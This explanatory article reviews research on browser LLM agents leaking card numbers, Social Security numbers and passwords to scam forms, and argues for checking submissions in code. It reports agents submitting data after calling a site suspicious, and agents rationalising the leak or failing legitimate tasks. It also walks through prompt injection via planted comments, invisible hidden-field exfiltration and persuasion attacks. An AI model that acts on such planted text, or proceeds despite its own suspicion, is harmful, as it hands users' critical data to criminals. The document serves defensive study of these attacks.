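# Blocking sensitive data when an LLM agent submits it, whatever the agent thinks of the site

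## How an agent sends data to a website

A browser agent is a program that operates websites on a person's behalf. The person types a request in ordinary language, such as "book me a hotel in New York", and a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses which links to click and what to type. Some agents are built into a browser, like the one in Perplexity's Comet, while others, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, are browser extensions.

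Many tasks on the web involve submitting personal data through a form, so people who use an agent for shopping, job applications or returns give it a profile to draw on. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a profile typically contains: name, address, payment card, and sometimes a Social Security number (the identity number that US tax offices and lenders use) or a one-time login code. Card details, Social Security numbers and login codes are critical data, meaning personal data whose loss does serious harm. Passwords are also critical data. Critical data cannot be retrieved once the wrong party has it.

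One proposed defence is a submission filter, which is code outside the agent that inspects each submission before it goes out. The filter allows the submission, blocks it or asks the user, regardless of the model's assessment of the site. A submission here is any action that sends data out of the user's control, most commonly posting a web form.

### A refund form, step by step

Suppose a customer has returned a pair of shoes and asks an agent to claim the refund. The agent has the customer's profile and reaches a page with a form.

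| Part of the form | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Visible site | A page with the shop's name and logo |
| Fields | Name, email, card number, Social Security number |
| Critical data among them | Card number, Social Security number |
| Destination | A server with an unrelated address, run by a stranger to the shop |

A shop could plausibly want the first three fields. No shop needs a Social Security number to refund a pair of shoes.

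The agent consists of the model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model. *WebFovea* (2026), a paper on agents that work from screenshots, points out that the model never touches the browser directly; the harness applies the model's decision to the page and returns the result to the model.

The harness first converts the page into a form the model can process. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) divides these forms into machine-readable text, screenshots and combinations of the two. The text usually comes from the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, or from the accessibility tree, a simplified version for screen readers. According to Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, when the harness uses text, it attaches an identifier to each element and the model names that identifier in its reply. With a screenshot, the model gives the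 coordinates to click.

Next the model writes some reasoning and picks one action. In a hotel-booking example from *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a screenshot-based agent, the model writes that the calendar is now visible and that it will click on 24 November, then outputs a click at a pair of coordinates. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) represents an action as a triple (e, o, v) of element, operation and value. On the refund form, one action would be the card-number field, the operation "type", and the customer's card number. The harness carries out the action and shows the model the changed page, and the loop of observing, reasoning and acting starts again. Four rounds of typing and one click on "Submit" would finish the form.

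An ordinary form sends nothing to the site while the agent types. When the agent clicks to submit it, the browser puts the names and values of the form's fields into a request in HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange messages. Mozilla's *Sending form data*, a tutorial for web developers, explains the two settings that matter most. The "method" setting determines how the data travels. With POST, the usual choice for sensitive data, the body of the request carries the payload, a string of pairs (name=…&email=…&card=…&ssn=…). The "action" setting gives the destination, the address of the server that will receive the payload. Whoever wrote the page chose that address, and it can belong to a different site from the one on the screen. The user can see the request only by opening the browser's developer tools.

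A person looking at the refund page therefore sees a logo and four boxes, and none of that settles where the data will go. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, make the same point about agents. An attacker can write whatever label they like on a button, and agents read those labels. The real effect of the click depends on the form's method, its destination and the values in its fields. (A destination with an unfamiliar address does not prove fraud, either. Plenty of honest sites embed a payment form from another company.)

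The payload can also include data the agent didn't type. Web pages may contain hidden inputs, which are fields that visitors don't see. Iqbal notes that the browser submits these inputs with their form even though they are missing from the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads only that tree can submit a field it never saw.

### How the data reaches the wrong party

The simplest way is for the agent to fill in a form on a scam site, such as a fake refund page with a Social Security field. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers had Comet shop for an Apple Watch on a fake Walmart site. In some runs, it entered the stored card and address and placed the order within seconds, without checking with the user first. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* (2026) tested generated sites that contained no hidden text and no instructions aimed at an AI. Across twelve recent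 LLMs and three agent frameworks, these sites could obtain sensitive data even from agents explicitly told not to share it.

Adding manipulative text to a deceptive page sometimes gains the attacker nothing, according to tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Harness Matters*. They tested six open-source harness set-ups on deceptive pages, including "naive" versions that kept the out-of-place field or button but left out all the manipulative text. With one harness, SeeAct, the naive versions of the prompt-injection pages succeeded 50.00% of the time and the versions with attack text 49.37%. In one type of case, a credit-card field appeared in a course-selection form, and the agent could mistake it for part of the task and fill it in. From the logs, Wu and colleagues suggest that crude attack wording occasionally triggers the model's safety training, while a plain extra field contains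 nothing to trigger it. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the pages were laboratory copies and the comparison varied by harness.

A second way is prompt injection, which is text placed in content that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The site itself can be honest. Suppose the shop's real refund page shows customer comments, and one comment tells AI assistants to paste the customer's card number into the public comment box "for verification". A human reader would ignore this, but an agent might comply because the comment and the customer's request reach the model as one stream of text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to this mixing of a trusted request and an untrusted page in a single context, with only textual separators between them. Iqbal cites hidden instructions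 in Reddit posts and comments that led deployed agents to leak one-time login codes and card numbers.

The third way is through hidden fields that the agent fills in unasked. An early demonstration was the Environmental Injection Attack, which Liao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. On copies of real web pages, they added an invisible field next to the genuine one, with a note in the page's code falsely describing it as the right place for, say, the recipient's name. Their target agent, SeeAct, first chose its next action from a screenshot. The screenshot looked normal, so the agent correctly decided to type the recipient's name. It then searched the page's code for the matching field, and the note misled it into choosing the invisible one. A script on the page sent off whatever the agent typed without waiting for a click on "Submit", then removed the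 field, and the agent carried on with its task.

When the agent ran on GPT-4V, a 2023 model, the attack succeeded at 70% of the 177 test steps with the injection in its most effective position. Averaged over all positions, it succeeded 38% to 45% of the time, depending on the style of injection. Warnings in the agent's standing instructions made almost no difference.

The Environmental Injection Attack still relied on a misleading note, so it is also a kind of prompt injection. Ghost Field Exfiltration uses no such note. In *AI, Fill This Form*, Santos, Terada and colleagues (2026) built 100 web pages that each showed a visitor one email box and a submit button. Each page also had fields that were invisible to a person but present in the DOM, with names that matched items of personal data. The researchers gave Claude for Chrome a fictitious person's details, told it to fill in the page, and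 let it act without asking for confirmation. In 100 runs per model, the agent sent data for all the hidden fields 64% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 27% with Sonnet 4.6 and 19% with Opus 4.6.

The larger models did better. Opus 4.6 never gave up the full set of data when the hidden fields asked for technical secrets such as access keys. It did so in five of twenty runs when they asked for personal identification and in eight of twenty when they asked for location, though these samples are too small to give precise rates. Santos and colleagues conclude that the models recognised sensitive kinds of data but did not notice that the fields were invisible. Opus leaked everything in 39% of runs when the user pasted the data straight into the chat, against under 12% when it had to fetch the data from a document or a link. The researchers guess that the model treats data the user pastes in as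 cleared for use.

If the refund form had worked this way, the customer would have seen boxes only for name and email, but submitting the form would also have sent the card and Social Security numbers.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that holds one party's authority and ends up using it for another. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a computer company that rented out time on its machines. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to do, and the billing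 records were lost.

The compiler drew authority from both the user and its own special permission, and could not track which one it was using. This was not a bug in the usual sense. A browser agent is in much the same position, because it holds the customer's profile and often their logged-in accounts, and it takes direction from text that strangers wrote. A comment on a web page cannot send a card number by itself, but an agent that has the number can send it by acting on the comment. The scam site fits this pattern slightly less well, since the customer did ask for the form to be filled in and the mistake lies in who receives it.

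Hardy proposed that whoever names a file must also hand over the permission to write to it, so that the compiler can no longer use the wrong authority by accident. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models allow such a clean fix. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop that attack by keeping commands and data apart. A language model does not separate them internally and only predicts the next piece of text, which makes it an "inherently confusable deputy". David C therefore advises developers to assume some confusion will remain and to use ordinary deterministic code to limit what a confused system can do.

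### Where a defence can act

A defence can go in four places in the loop above. It can change what the agent reads, for instance by removing strangers' comments from the refund page before they reach the model. It can influence the agent's reasoning, for instance with an instruction to consider whether the site is a scam. It can control the action, by holding the submission until code has checked the payload and the destination. Or it can check the agent's reply to the user, but this is too late to protect the data, since any warning about the refund page would come after the stranger's server had received the card number.

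Submission filters belong at the action. Another name for what they do is output-level interception, and the word "output" needs some care, because *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, uses "output guardrail" both for checks on replies to users and for checks on actions that reach outside systems. Only the latter can stop a submission. *LivePI* (2026), which tests defences against prompt injection, describes the check just before an action runs as the "last boundary before side effects". (A filter can catch the outgoing request at more than one point between the model's choice and the network.)

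Most research on defending agents has focused on stages before the agent acts. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted 92 papers by where their main defence steps in, and those that act before the model starts reasoning outnumbered the later ones by more than three to one. Existing agents also stop few attacks at the action itself. Wu and colleagues traced where attacks from web pages failed in six harness set-ups. The four that use fixed rules to translate the model's choice into browser commands stopped no attacks at that last step, and the two that use a language model for the translation stopped under 5% there. None of these harnesses had a deliberate safety check at the action, so the figures don't show how well one would work. Wu and colleagues would use such checks only as a fallback, because they argue that a harmful task looks harmless at each step once it is broken into single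 clicks and keystrokes.

Agents sometimes submit data to a site even after calling it suspicious. This detection-action gap is a reason to check the agent's actions regardless of how it judges the site.

A filter can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful submission that the filter allows, as when the refund form's payload reaches the stranger's server. A false block is a legitimate submission that the filter stops. For example, if the same customer later opens a bank account and the bank's genuine form requires a Social Security number, stopping that submission is a false block. The miss rate is the share of harmful submissions that the filter allows, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate submissions that it stops. A filter can easily bring the miss rate to zero by blocking everything, or the false-block rate to zero by blocking nothing. Because most forms are legitimate,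 even a low false-block rate adds up. At 1%, an agent that submits 300 legitimate forms a year would have about three of them stopped.

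## The view that the submission should be checked, not the agent's reasoning

The argument for a submission filter starts from the detection-action gap. A defence that relies on the agent's suspicion fails whenever the agent suspects nothing, and because of the gap, it can also fail when the agent suspects the site.

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* makes this argument most directly. It concludes that a defence that waits for the agent to recognise an attack is "gating on the wrong signal", and it calls for output-level interception that works independently of the agent's reasoning. The evidence comes from Scammer4U, a benchmark the researchers published in May 2026.

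### The Scammer4U experiment

Scammer4U consists of 91 scam websites and ten "benign twins", legitimate sites that ask for the same information. The researchers gave each agent a profile that included a Social Security number, a payment card and a password, sent it to a site, and recorded what the site received. A session counted as a leak if any critical data reached the attacker's server.

The experiment tested four models under four sets of instructions. The first gave no privacy guidance, the second added a one-line reminder about privacy, the third added a phishing checklist, and the fourth told the agent to stop before any submission and ask itself whether the site was safe. With five runs of each combination, there were 1,820 sessions on scam sites for each set of instructions and about 7,500 sessions in total.

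| Instructions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.5% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Reminder | 36.4% | 47.7% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 62.4% |
| Checklist | 19.1% | 38.9% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 51.9% |
| Reflection | 24.0% | 36.1% | 77.4% | 60.7% | 49.4% |

The figures are the share of sessions that leaked data. About 87% of sessions reached the attacker's form, so the lower figures are mostly not due to agents failing to reach it.

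Before the first run, the researchers wrote down which results would prove them wrong. They would have given up their claim that instructions alone are not enough if any set of instructions had cut leakage across the four models by 30 percentage points or more. The reflection prompt cut it by 23.3 points.

That is a fairly narrow pass, and the 30-point threshold is a judgement call. Haiku's leakage fell by 35.4 points with the checklist and Gemini's by 32.4 with reflection, so each passes the threshold alone. Llama's leakage hardly changed under any of the instructions. Without Llama, the average fall under reflection is about 29 points, still just short of the threshold. Instructions clearly helped three of the four models. For a supporter of filters, the leakage that remained is more persuasive. Even the combination of model and prompt with the lowest rate leaked critical data in 19.1%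 of scam sessions, or about one in five.

The researchers also studied which features make a scam site work. Most of the scam sites came in matched pairs that differed in one design choice, so a difference in leakage within a pair could be attributed to that choice.

| Design choice | Difference in leakage | q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant or subtle deception | 7.2 points | 0.31 |
| Urgency cues, such as countdown timers | 4.1 points | 0.49 |
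| Style of prompt injection (visible, hidden, or posing as a system message) | 1.7 points | 0.56 |
| Single form or chat conversation | 4.9 points | 0.56 |

A q-value measures statistical significance, adjusted for multiple comparisons. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05, and none of the four came near it. The urgency result is the surprising one, because urgency is among the most reliable tricks in phishing aimed at people. Their explanation is that an agent reading a countdown timer does not feel rushed.

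An experiment like this could easily miss a real difference of four or five points, so these null results don't prove that the features have no effect. They do suggest that no single feature accounts for most of the leakage, which supports the case for a filter. A defence tuned to hidden text, for example, would miss the sites with visible text. A filter could check submissions on all 91 sites, because every site needed the agent to submit something.

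### Suspicion without stopping

The central result is that agents often leaked critical data even when they had flagged the site as suspicious. A separate language model read each agent's reasoning to judge whether it had flagged the site. Under the reflection prompt, agents leaked critical data in 35.9% of flagged sessions and 66.1% of the others. The second claim the researchers made in advance was that recognising an attack does not reliably stop the submission. They would have dropped this claim if the leak rate in flagged sessions had been 10% or less, and the actual rate was well above that.

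Agents leaked data 30.2 percentage points less often when they had flagged the site than when they had not. The researchers call this difference the detection-action gap, and the benchmark's project page wrongly describes it as how much worse agents did than one would expect if noticing meant stopping. If noticing always meant stopping, flagged sessions would never leak, so the shortfall is the full 35.9% of flagged sessions that did.

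The agents wrote down poor reasons for carrying on. In some sessions the agent wrote that it had done its due diligence and could proceed, and in others that the page looked like a real bank's login page or that the form was secure because its own text claimed so. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* concludes that in these cases the reasoning accompanies the action but does not control it.

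The transcripts also fit the explanation that the agent's reasoning controlled its actions but was bad. An agent that writes "I have checked enough, so I will continue" and then continues is acting on its reasoning. Training might improve bad reasoning, but that would only help if the reasoning affects the agent's actions. The leak rates alone can't show whether it does, and it probably does in some sessions and not in others.

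The agent may also become suspicious of a site too late to protect the data. The paper takes its title from a session in which Llama 4 Scout sent a Social Security number, a card number and the card's security code over several steps, and only then reported, "I strongly suspect that this website is a scam". The 35.9% may include sessions like this one as well as sessions in which the agent voiced its suspicion first and submitted anyway.

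Other tests have found similar behaviour. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* covers a test from 1Password, which sells a password manager. Some models that identified phishing pages almost perfectly when asked still carried out the scam when given an email account, a browser and a password vault. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents acknowledged suspicious conditions and proceeded, sometimes because they treated the user's request as permission.

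The four models in Scammer4U are old, and three of them are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, along with two small open-weight models. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, the seven models leaked account information to phishing pages in 19.9% (Sonnet 5) to 76.7% of runs. Opus 4.8 leaked it in 31.2%.

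One detail of these results is particularly good for the case for filters. Some of the test pages had the right host name but an unencrypted connection, which makes the page an unsafe place to send a password. Opus 4.8 leaked in 51.6% of those cases on average, against 4.7% when the page showed a certificate warning. Whether a connection is encrypted is visible in the first few letters of the address, and a line of code can check it every time. (Such a check would stop few real scams by itself, since scammers can encrypt their sites too.)

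### What stopping on suspicion would achieve

Suppose that a developer took the agents' suspicion at face value and wrote a harness that ends the session whenever the agent flags a site. The published rates are enough to estimate how much this would help. Let *f* be the share of sessions that the agent flagged under the reflection prompt. Since leakage over all sessions was 49.4%,

35.9*f* + 66.1(1 − *f*) = 49.4

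and *f* comes out at 16.7 / 30.2, or about 55%. This assumes that the three rates cover the same sessions. For every 1,000 sessions, the numbers then look like this:

| | Sessions | Leak rate | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flagged the site | 553 | 35.9% | 199 |
| Agent did not flag the site | 447 | 66.1% | 295 |
| All | 1,000 | 49.4% | 494 |

Ending every flagged session would prevent at most 199 of the 494 leaks. The other 295 would still happen, so about 30% of all sessions would leak data. That share would be somewhat higher if some agents expressed suspicion only after submitting the data.

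The best argument in the data for checking submissions is that most leaks come from sessions in which the agent raised no suspicion. The detection-action gap is a weaker argument because a future model might close it, or a developer might close it in code by blocking submission whenever the agent raises suspicion, and most of the leaks would still occur.

To do better than a harness that stops on suspicion, a filter would only need to let through fewer than 295 of the 494 harmful submissions (about 60%).

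The agent's suspicion carries information, since flagged sessions leaked a little over half as often as the rest, so calling it "the wrong signal" is still too strong. It is harder to say how much of the difference suspicion *causes*. Agents may flag the crudest sites most often, and those sites might have had less success anyway. The researchers found a similar problem elsewhere in their data. Across the whole benchmark, subtle attacks seemed more dangerous than blatant ones, but only because the subtle sites happened to be in categories where agents leaked more to begin with. In matched pairs, the blatant attacks were more dangerous. The comparison of flagged and unflagged sessions doesn't use matched pairs, although the difference holds within each of the four model families.

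A filter can use the agent's suspicion without depending on it. If the agent flags the refund page, that can be one more reason to block the submission, but the lack of a flag should never count as a reason to allow it, because the scammer wants the agent to feel safe and has little to gain from making it suspicious. As a hypothetical example, a filter that missed one harmful submission in five, equally often whether or not the agent was suspicious, would alone reduce leakage from 49.4% to about 10%. If the harness also stopped flagged sessions in time, leakage would fall to about 6%. This would add some false blocks, since agents may be suspicious of honest sites as well.

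### From the gap to a filter

The experiment shows that instructions to the agent fall short as a defence, but not that a filter would work. All four conditions were instructions, and the project page reports no test of a filter. A filter could miss harmful submissions, or block so many legitimate ones that people turn it off. The researchers present interception as motivated by their findings, which is fair.

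The agents leaked nothing on the ten benign twins, but however that result is interpreted, it does not show how many honest submissions a filter would stop. The project page defines a leak as critical data reaching an attacker's server. A harmless site has no such server, so agents that filled in the harmless forms as asked would still score 0%. The researchers instead take the result as evidence that agents do not submit data whenever they meet a form. That interpretation holds only if the agents withheld critical data from the harmless sites, in which case they were failing at legitimate tasks while giving the same data to scammers most of the time.

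*CredLeakBench* handles this better. Ahmed and colleagues paired phishing scenarios with legitimate versions and counted how often the agent left the legitimate form unsubmitted. A low leak rate may only mean that the agent rarely submits forms at all. When Opus 4.8 had only to sort an inbox, with no request to log in anywhere, it leaked in 1.8% of phishing runs, but it also left the form unsubmitted in 88.3% of legitimate runs.

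Scammer4U lists several limits. The profile was American, the agents worked in English, and the scam sites came from templates, unlike live phishing sites, which use scripts and throwaway servers to avoid detection. The paper suggests reading the leak rates as a lower bound. That may be right about the attackers, but the experiment also left out protections that real users have, such as browser warnings about known scam sites, which tend to lower the rates.

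### What independence means

A submission filter can be "independent of the agent's reasoning" in several senses. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people authorise what their agents do, borrows a useful test from login security. A second login factor adds protection only if an attacker who has the first is no closer to getting the second, which depends on where each factor sits and who can operate it. The equivalent question for a submission filter is how much more work an attacker who has already fooled the agent must do to get past the filter.

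At a minimum, the check must be separate code that runs outside the agent, and every submission must pass through it. A rule in the agent's instructions doesn't qualify, however strict the wording. In some runs, Ahmed and colleagues gave agents a "vault policy" to release account information only to trusted destinations, but nothing enforced it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, leakage fell by 10.5 points, but completion of legitimate tasks fell by 56.3 points.

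A stricter check also excludes the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent on the refund page writes, "The shop needs the Social Security number to verify the customer's identity." A checking model that reads this sentence may accept the explanation. A shoe refund doesn't require the number, so a model that sees only the customer's request and the proposed submission would have to invent a reason to allow it.

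The strictest kind of checker receives neither the agent's reasoning nor the page's text. Withholding the page's text matters most when the checker is a language model, since a comment on the page that manipulates the agent could manipulate the checker too.

| Check | Separate code | No access to agent's reasoning | No exposure to page text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection prompt in Scammer4U | No | No | No |
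| Second model that reads the page and the agent's reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Second model that reads the page only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that sees the user's request and the proposed action | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Fixed rule on payload and destination | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The entry in the last column is "mostly" because the attacker writes part of every submission. On the refund page, the attacker chose the form's field names and the server's address. A field name can't change a fixed rule, but a misleading one may still let sensitive data through.

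Anthropic built a check of this kind for Claude Code, its programming agent. A classifier decides whether to block each action the agent proposes. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent issues), but not the agent's other text or the tools' output. Anthropic calls this "reasoning-blind by design". The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans use auto mode, which includes this classifier, by default from 14 August 2026. The classifier checks a programming agent's actions rather than web form submissions, but it shows that a company can run an independent check on every action of a widely used product.

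Keeping the filter independent by withholding the page also means it has less context. When the customer later opens a bank account, the reason the bank needs a Social Security number is on the page. A filter without access to the page has to get that context from somewhere else, such as the customer's original request.

### Chrome's critic and site limits

Google's Chrome browser applies several of these ideas. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design, which Google announced while the agent was still in preview. A planning model reads web pages and proposes actions. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action serves the user's stated goal and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't manipulate it directly. After a veto, the planner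 has to try something else, and after repeated vetoes it can hand control back to the user.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. The design has two lists of origins (roughly, site addresses). The agent may read pages from the first list, and may read and act on pages from the second. Data from one site can therefore reach only the sites where the agent may act. Google's first version had only the second list, and Parker says the company wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them.

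The browser enforces the lists in code, but a "gating function", which doesn't see untrusted web content, decides which origins are relevant to the task. When the agent tries to move to a new origin, a variant of the critic decides whether to allow it. The site limits therefore depend on how well a model judges relevance. Some other checks are fixed rules. One limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data. Another makes the agent ask the user before it visits sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks.

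The design is well suited to prompt injection, the main threat Parker has in mind. In the example of the comment planted on the shop's honest refund page, the critic never receives the comment. It receives a proposal to put a card number in a public comment box during a refund, which there is every reason to refuse. If the comment had sent the agent to a stranger's site, that site would probably have failed the relevance test.

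The fake refund page is a harder case. The customer asked for a refund, the agent is filling in a refund form, and if the customer supplied the link, the site looks relevant too. An action can match the user's goal and still send the data to a criminal. The critic might reject the Social Security number, but it would be less likely to reject the card. Chrome has other protections, such as scanning for scam sites and asking the user to confirm before a purchase or payment. But the critic only checks whether an action fits the task, and the view in this section requires a check on who will receive the data.

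Parker doesn't report how many attacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it blocks. Google measures attack success internally and uses the results to guide its engineering. Chrome is therefore good evidence that independent checks are practical to build, but it doesn't yet show how well they work.

### The "outer envelope"

A month before Parker's post, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, discussed the same problem. The draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), record that a participant listed as "aaj" proposed a deterministic "outer envelope" around the agent. Fixed controls would decide which sites the agent may act on for a given request, and on which sites it may paste data or use the browser's stored passwords and card numbers. In aaj's view, this would "lop off a major chunk of the attack surface". The actions the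 agent may still take would form an "inner envelope", where defences in the model itself might be good enough in many cases.

This position is more modest than the one in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, because it still gives the model's judgement a meaningful role. The motive is the same, though. The prospect of a never-ending arms race between attackers and models, which defenders would probably never win, frustrated aaj.

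Another participant, "mt_hates_irc", doubted that any envelope could be tight enough. If a user sets a price limit, a site can still steer the agent towards a product that costs a little more than it should. In reply, aaj described this as a different problem, because an overpriced sweater is less frightening than a merchant who can read the user's email. "Anything that is plausibly within the envelope is available", mt_hates_irc answered, and asked how anyone would define the boundary. I think aaj's distinction works for sweaters but less well for the fake refund page, where the loss of a card number is serious and the submission looks like exactly what the user asked for.

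The same sceptic pointed out that copies of an agent are all alike, unlike people, who fall for different tricks, so an attack that works on one copy will work on all of them. The generator behind *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* can produce thousands of deceptive sites in a few hours, which would let an attacker keep trying until one succeeds. A shared filter has the same weakness, since an attacker can probe a fixed rule repeatedly, just as they can probe a model. The rule's advantage is that its developers can read it and work out in advance what it will let through.

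Gabriel Brito, a participant at the meeting, did not want an envelope. He compared using an agent to delegating decisions to an untrusted person, and thought many of the problems discussed called for better-behaved agents.

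## The view that the agent's own judgement can be made good enough

A serious argument for better-behaved agents, which Brito prefers, is that the agent has read the customer's request, the page, and everything on the way there. It can work out, without a rule for either case, that a shop doesn't need a Social Security number to refund a pair of shoes and that a bank does need one to open an account.

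Good judgement can also help the agent finish the task safely. Suppose the shop really owes the customer money, but the link in the refund email leads to the fake page. A filter that blocks the form leaves the customer without a refund. An agent with good judgement would find the shop's real site and claim the refund there. Ahmed and colleagues call this recovery, and tested it in 672 phishing cases where the agent could find the genuine address in the user's account records or an old email. The seven models recovered in 0% to 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in these cases, but it never completed the login through the real site.

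Supporters of this view also expect newer models to resist deception better, and they can point out that warning the agent takes only one sentence.

### What developers report

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report that Anthropic published with the model, reports results on a prompt-injection benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan collected from public competitions. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% against the earlier Opus 5 and 9.2% against the most robust model from another company.

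These rates depend on which attacks are in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the same benchmark, before 670 attacks were added.

They also depend on the attacker's persistence. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against older Claude models on 40 programming scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. It succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, 27 against Opus 5 and 7 against Sonnet 5, so the newest model was the easiest of the three to fool. Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the exact set-up or get 200 attempts unnoticed. An earlier Anthropic card from February 2026 showed a similar pattern for agents that operate a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8%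 of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

With auto mode on, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios, the most impressive result for browser agents. The Decoder notes that this holds only with auto mode, which combines Anthropic's action classifier with a scan of incoming text for hidden instructions. Without it, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The rates without auto mode measure the models' own judgement, while the zero rate is partly due to a check on outgoing actions, which is what supporters of a submission filter want.

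All these tests measure whether an agent follows an instruction that an attacker planted, and a fake refund page doesn't need one.

### Persuasion and false contexts

Independent tests of older models found much higher rates. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted text where ordinary users can write on copies of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other sites. Each text combined a principle of human persuasion, such as authority or social proof, with a technique for manipulating language models, and urged the agent to click a button or link. Across 630 combinations of task and text, six models clicked 25% of the time on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

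GPT-5 was also the best at ordinary tasks, completing 89% of them, which gives some support to the idea that better models are safer. Llama 4 Maverick had a low click rate of 17%, but this is less reassuring because it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks and may have been too weak to follow the attacks.

Small changes to the attack made a large difference. Buttons worked more than three times as well as links, and mentioning the user's task raised success by up to nearly six times. Attacks that fooled GPT-5 also fooled the other models 82.5% of the time on average. Korgul and colleagues counted only the click that took the agent to the attacker's site, so an agent that clicked might still have refused to hand over data there.

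A web page can change the context in which an agent judges. LayerX, a browser-security company, demonstrated this with a puzzle page that rewarded wrong answers. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that all six AI browsers and extensions in the test then treated stealing the user's login credentials as another step in the game. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem and that Anthropic's patch failed.

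LayerX sells protection against such attacks and gives no success rate over repeated trials. It reported the flaw to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so the result may not apply to their current products. The result still shows that one false context could defeat products from several companies.

### ScamWorld

ScamWorld, published in November 2026, tests agents on scams designed for people. Wu and colleagues collected 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported, and used them to build working copies of 363 scam sites. The scam sites cover 26 languages and include fake shops, investment schemes, rental deposit scams and phishing pages. The researchers rebuilt 53 legitimate sites in the same way.

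Each task had a final action, such as confirming a payment or submitting a password. On the scam sites, a sign of the fraud always appeared on screen before that action. About half of the original sites already showed such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final action, even if it warned the user afterwards. It counted as detecting the scam if it stopped and warned the user.

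| Model | Deceived | Detected the scam | Completed legitimate tasks | Recognised scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% |

The first three columns of figures support the view that the agent's judgement can be good enough. All six models avoided most of the scams while completing nearly every legitimate task. Failures were concentrated on a minority of the 363 sites, since 186 deceived no model and 13 deceived all six.

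The type of request made the largest difference. Agents took the final action in 28% of scams where the request was for a payment, but in only 2% where it was for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

Real scams may be harder to detect, because they may show no visible sign of fraud before the payment. Some of the fake reviews and trust seals appeared only on the scam sites, which may have helped the agents identify those sites. Of the 1,700 episodes that ended in detection, 817 ended before the decisive evidence was on screen. Some agents also speculated that they were being tested, but excluding those episodes changed no rate by more than eight percentage points.

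The strongest evidence against relying on the agent's judgement comes from the 492 episodes in which agents were deceived. In 220 of them (45%), the agent named a risk specific to the site before going ahead. When asked directly whether each site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. They wrongly called 0% to 9% of legitimate sites scams, depending on the model.

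So the models could usually recognise a scam but often didn't use that ability during a task. The direct question may have made them check more carefully, and Wu and colleagues caution that recognising a risk when asked doesn't prove the models had noticed it earlier.

After the sign of fraud appeared, the agent opened an "About", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 deceived episodes. When the researchers explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, neither did so in any of 100 episodes.

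### How far a warning helps

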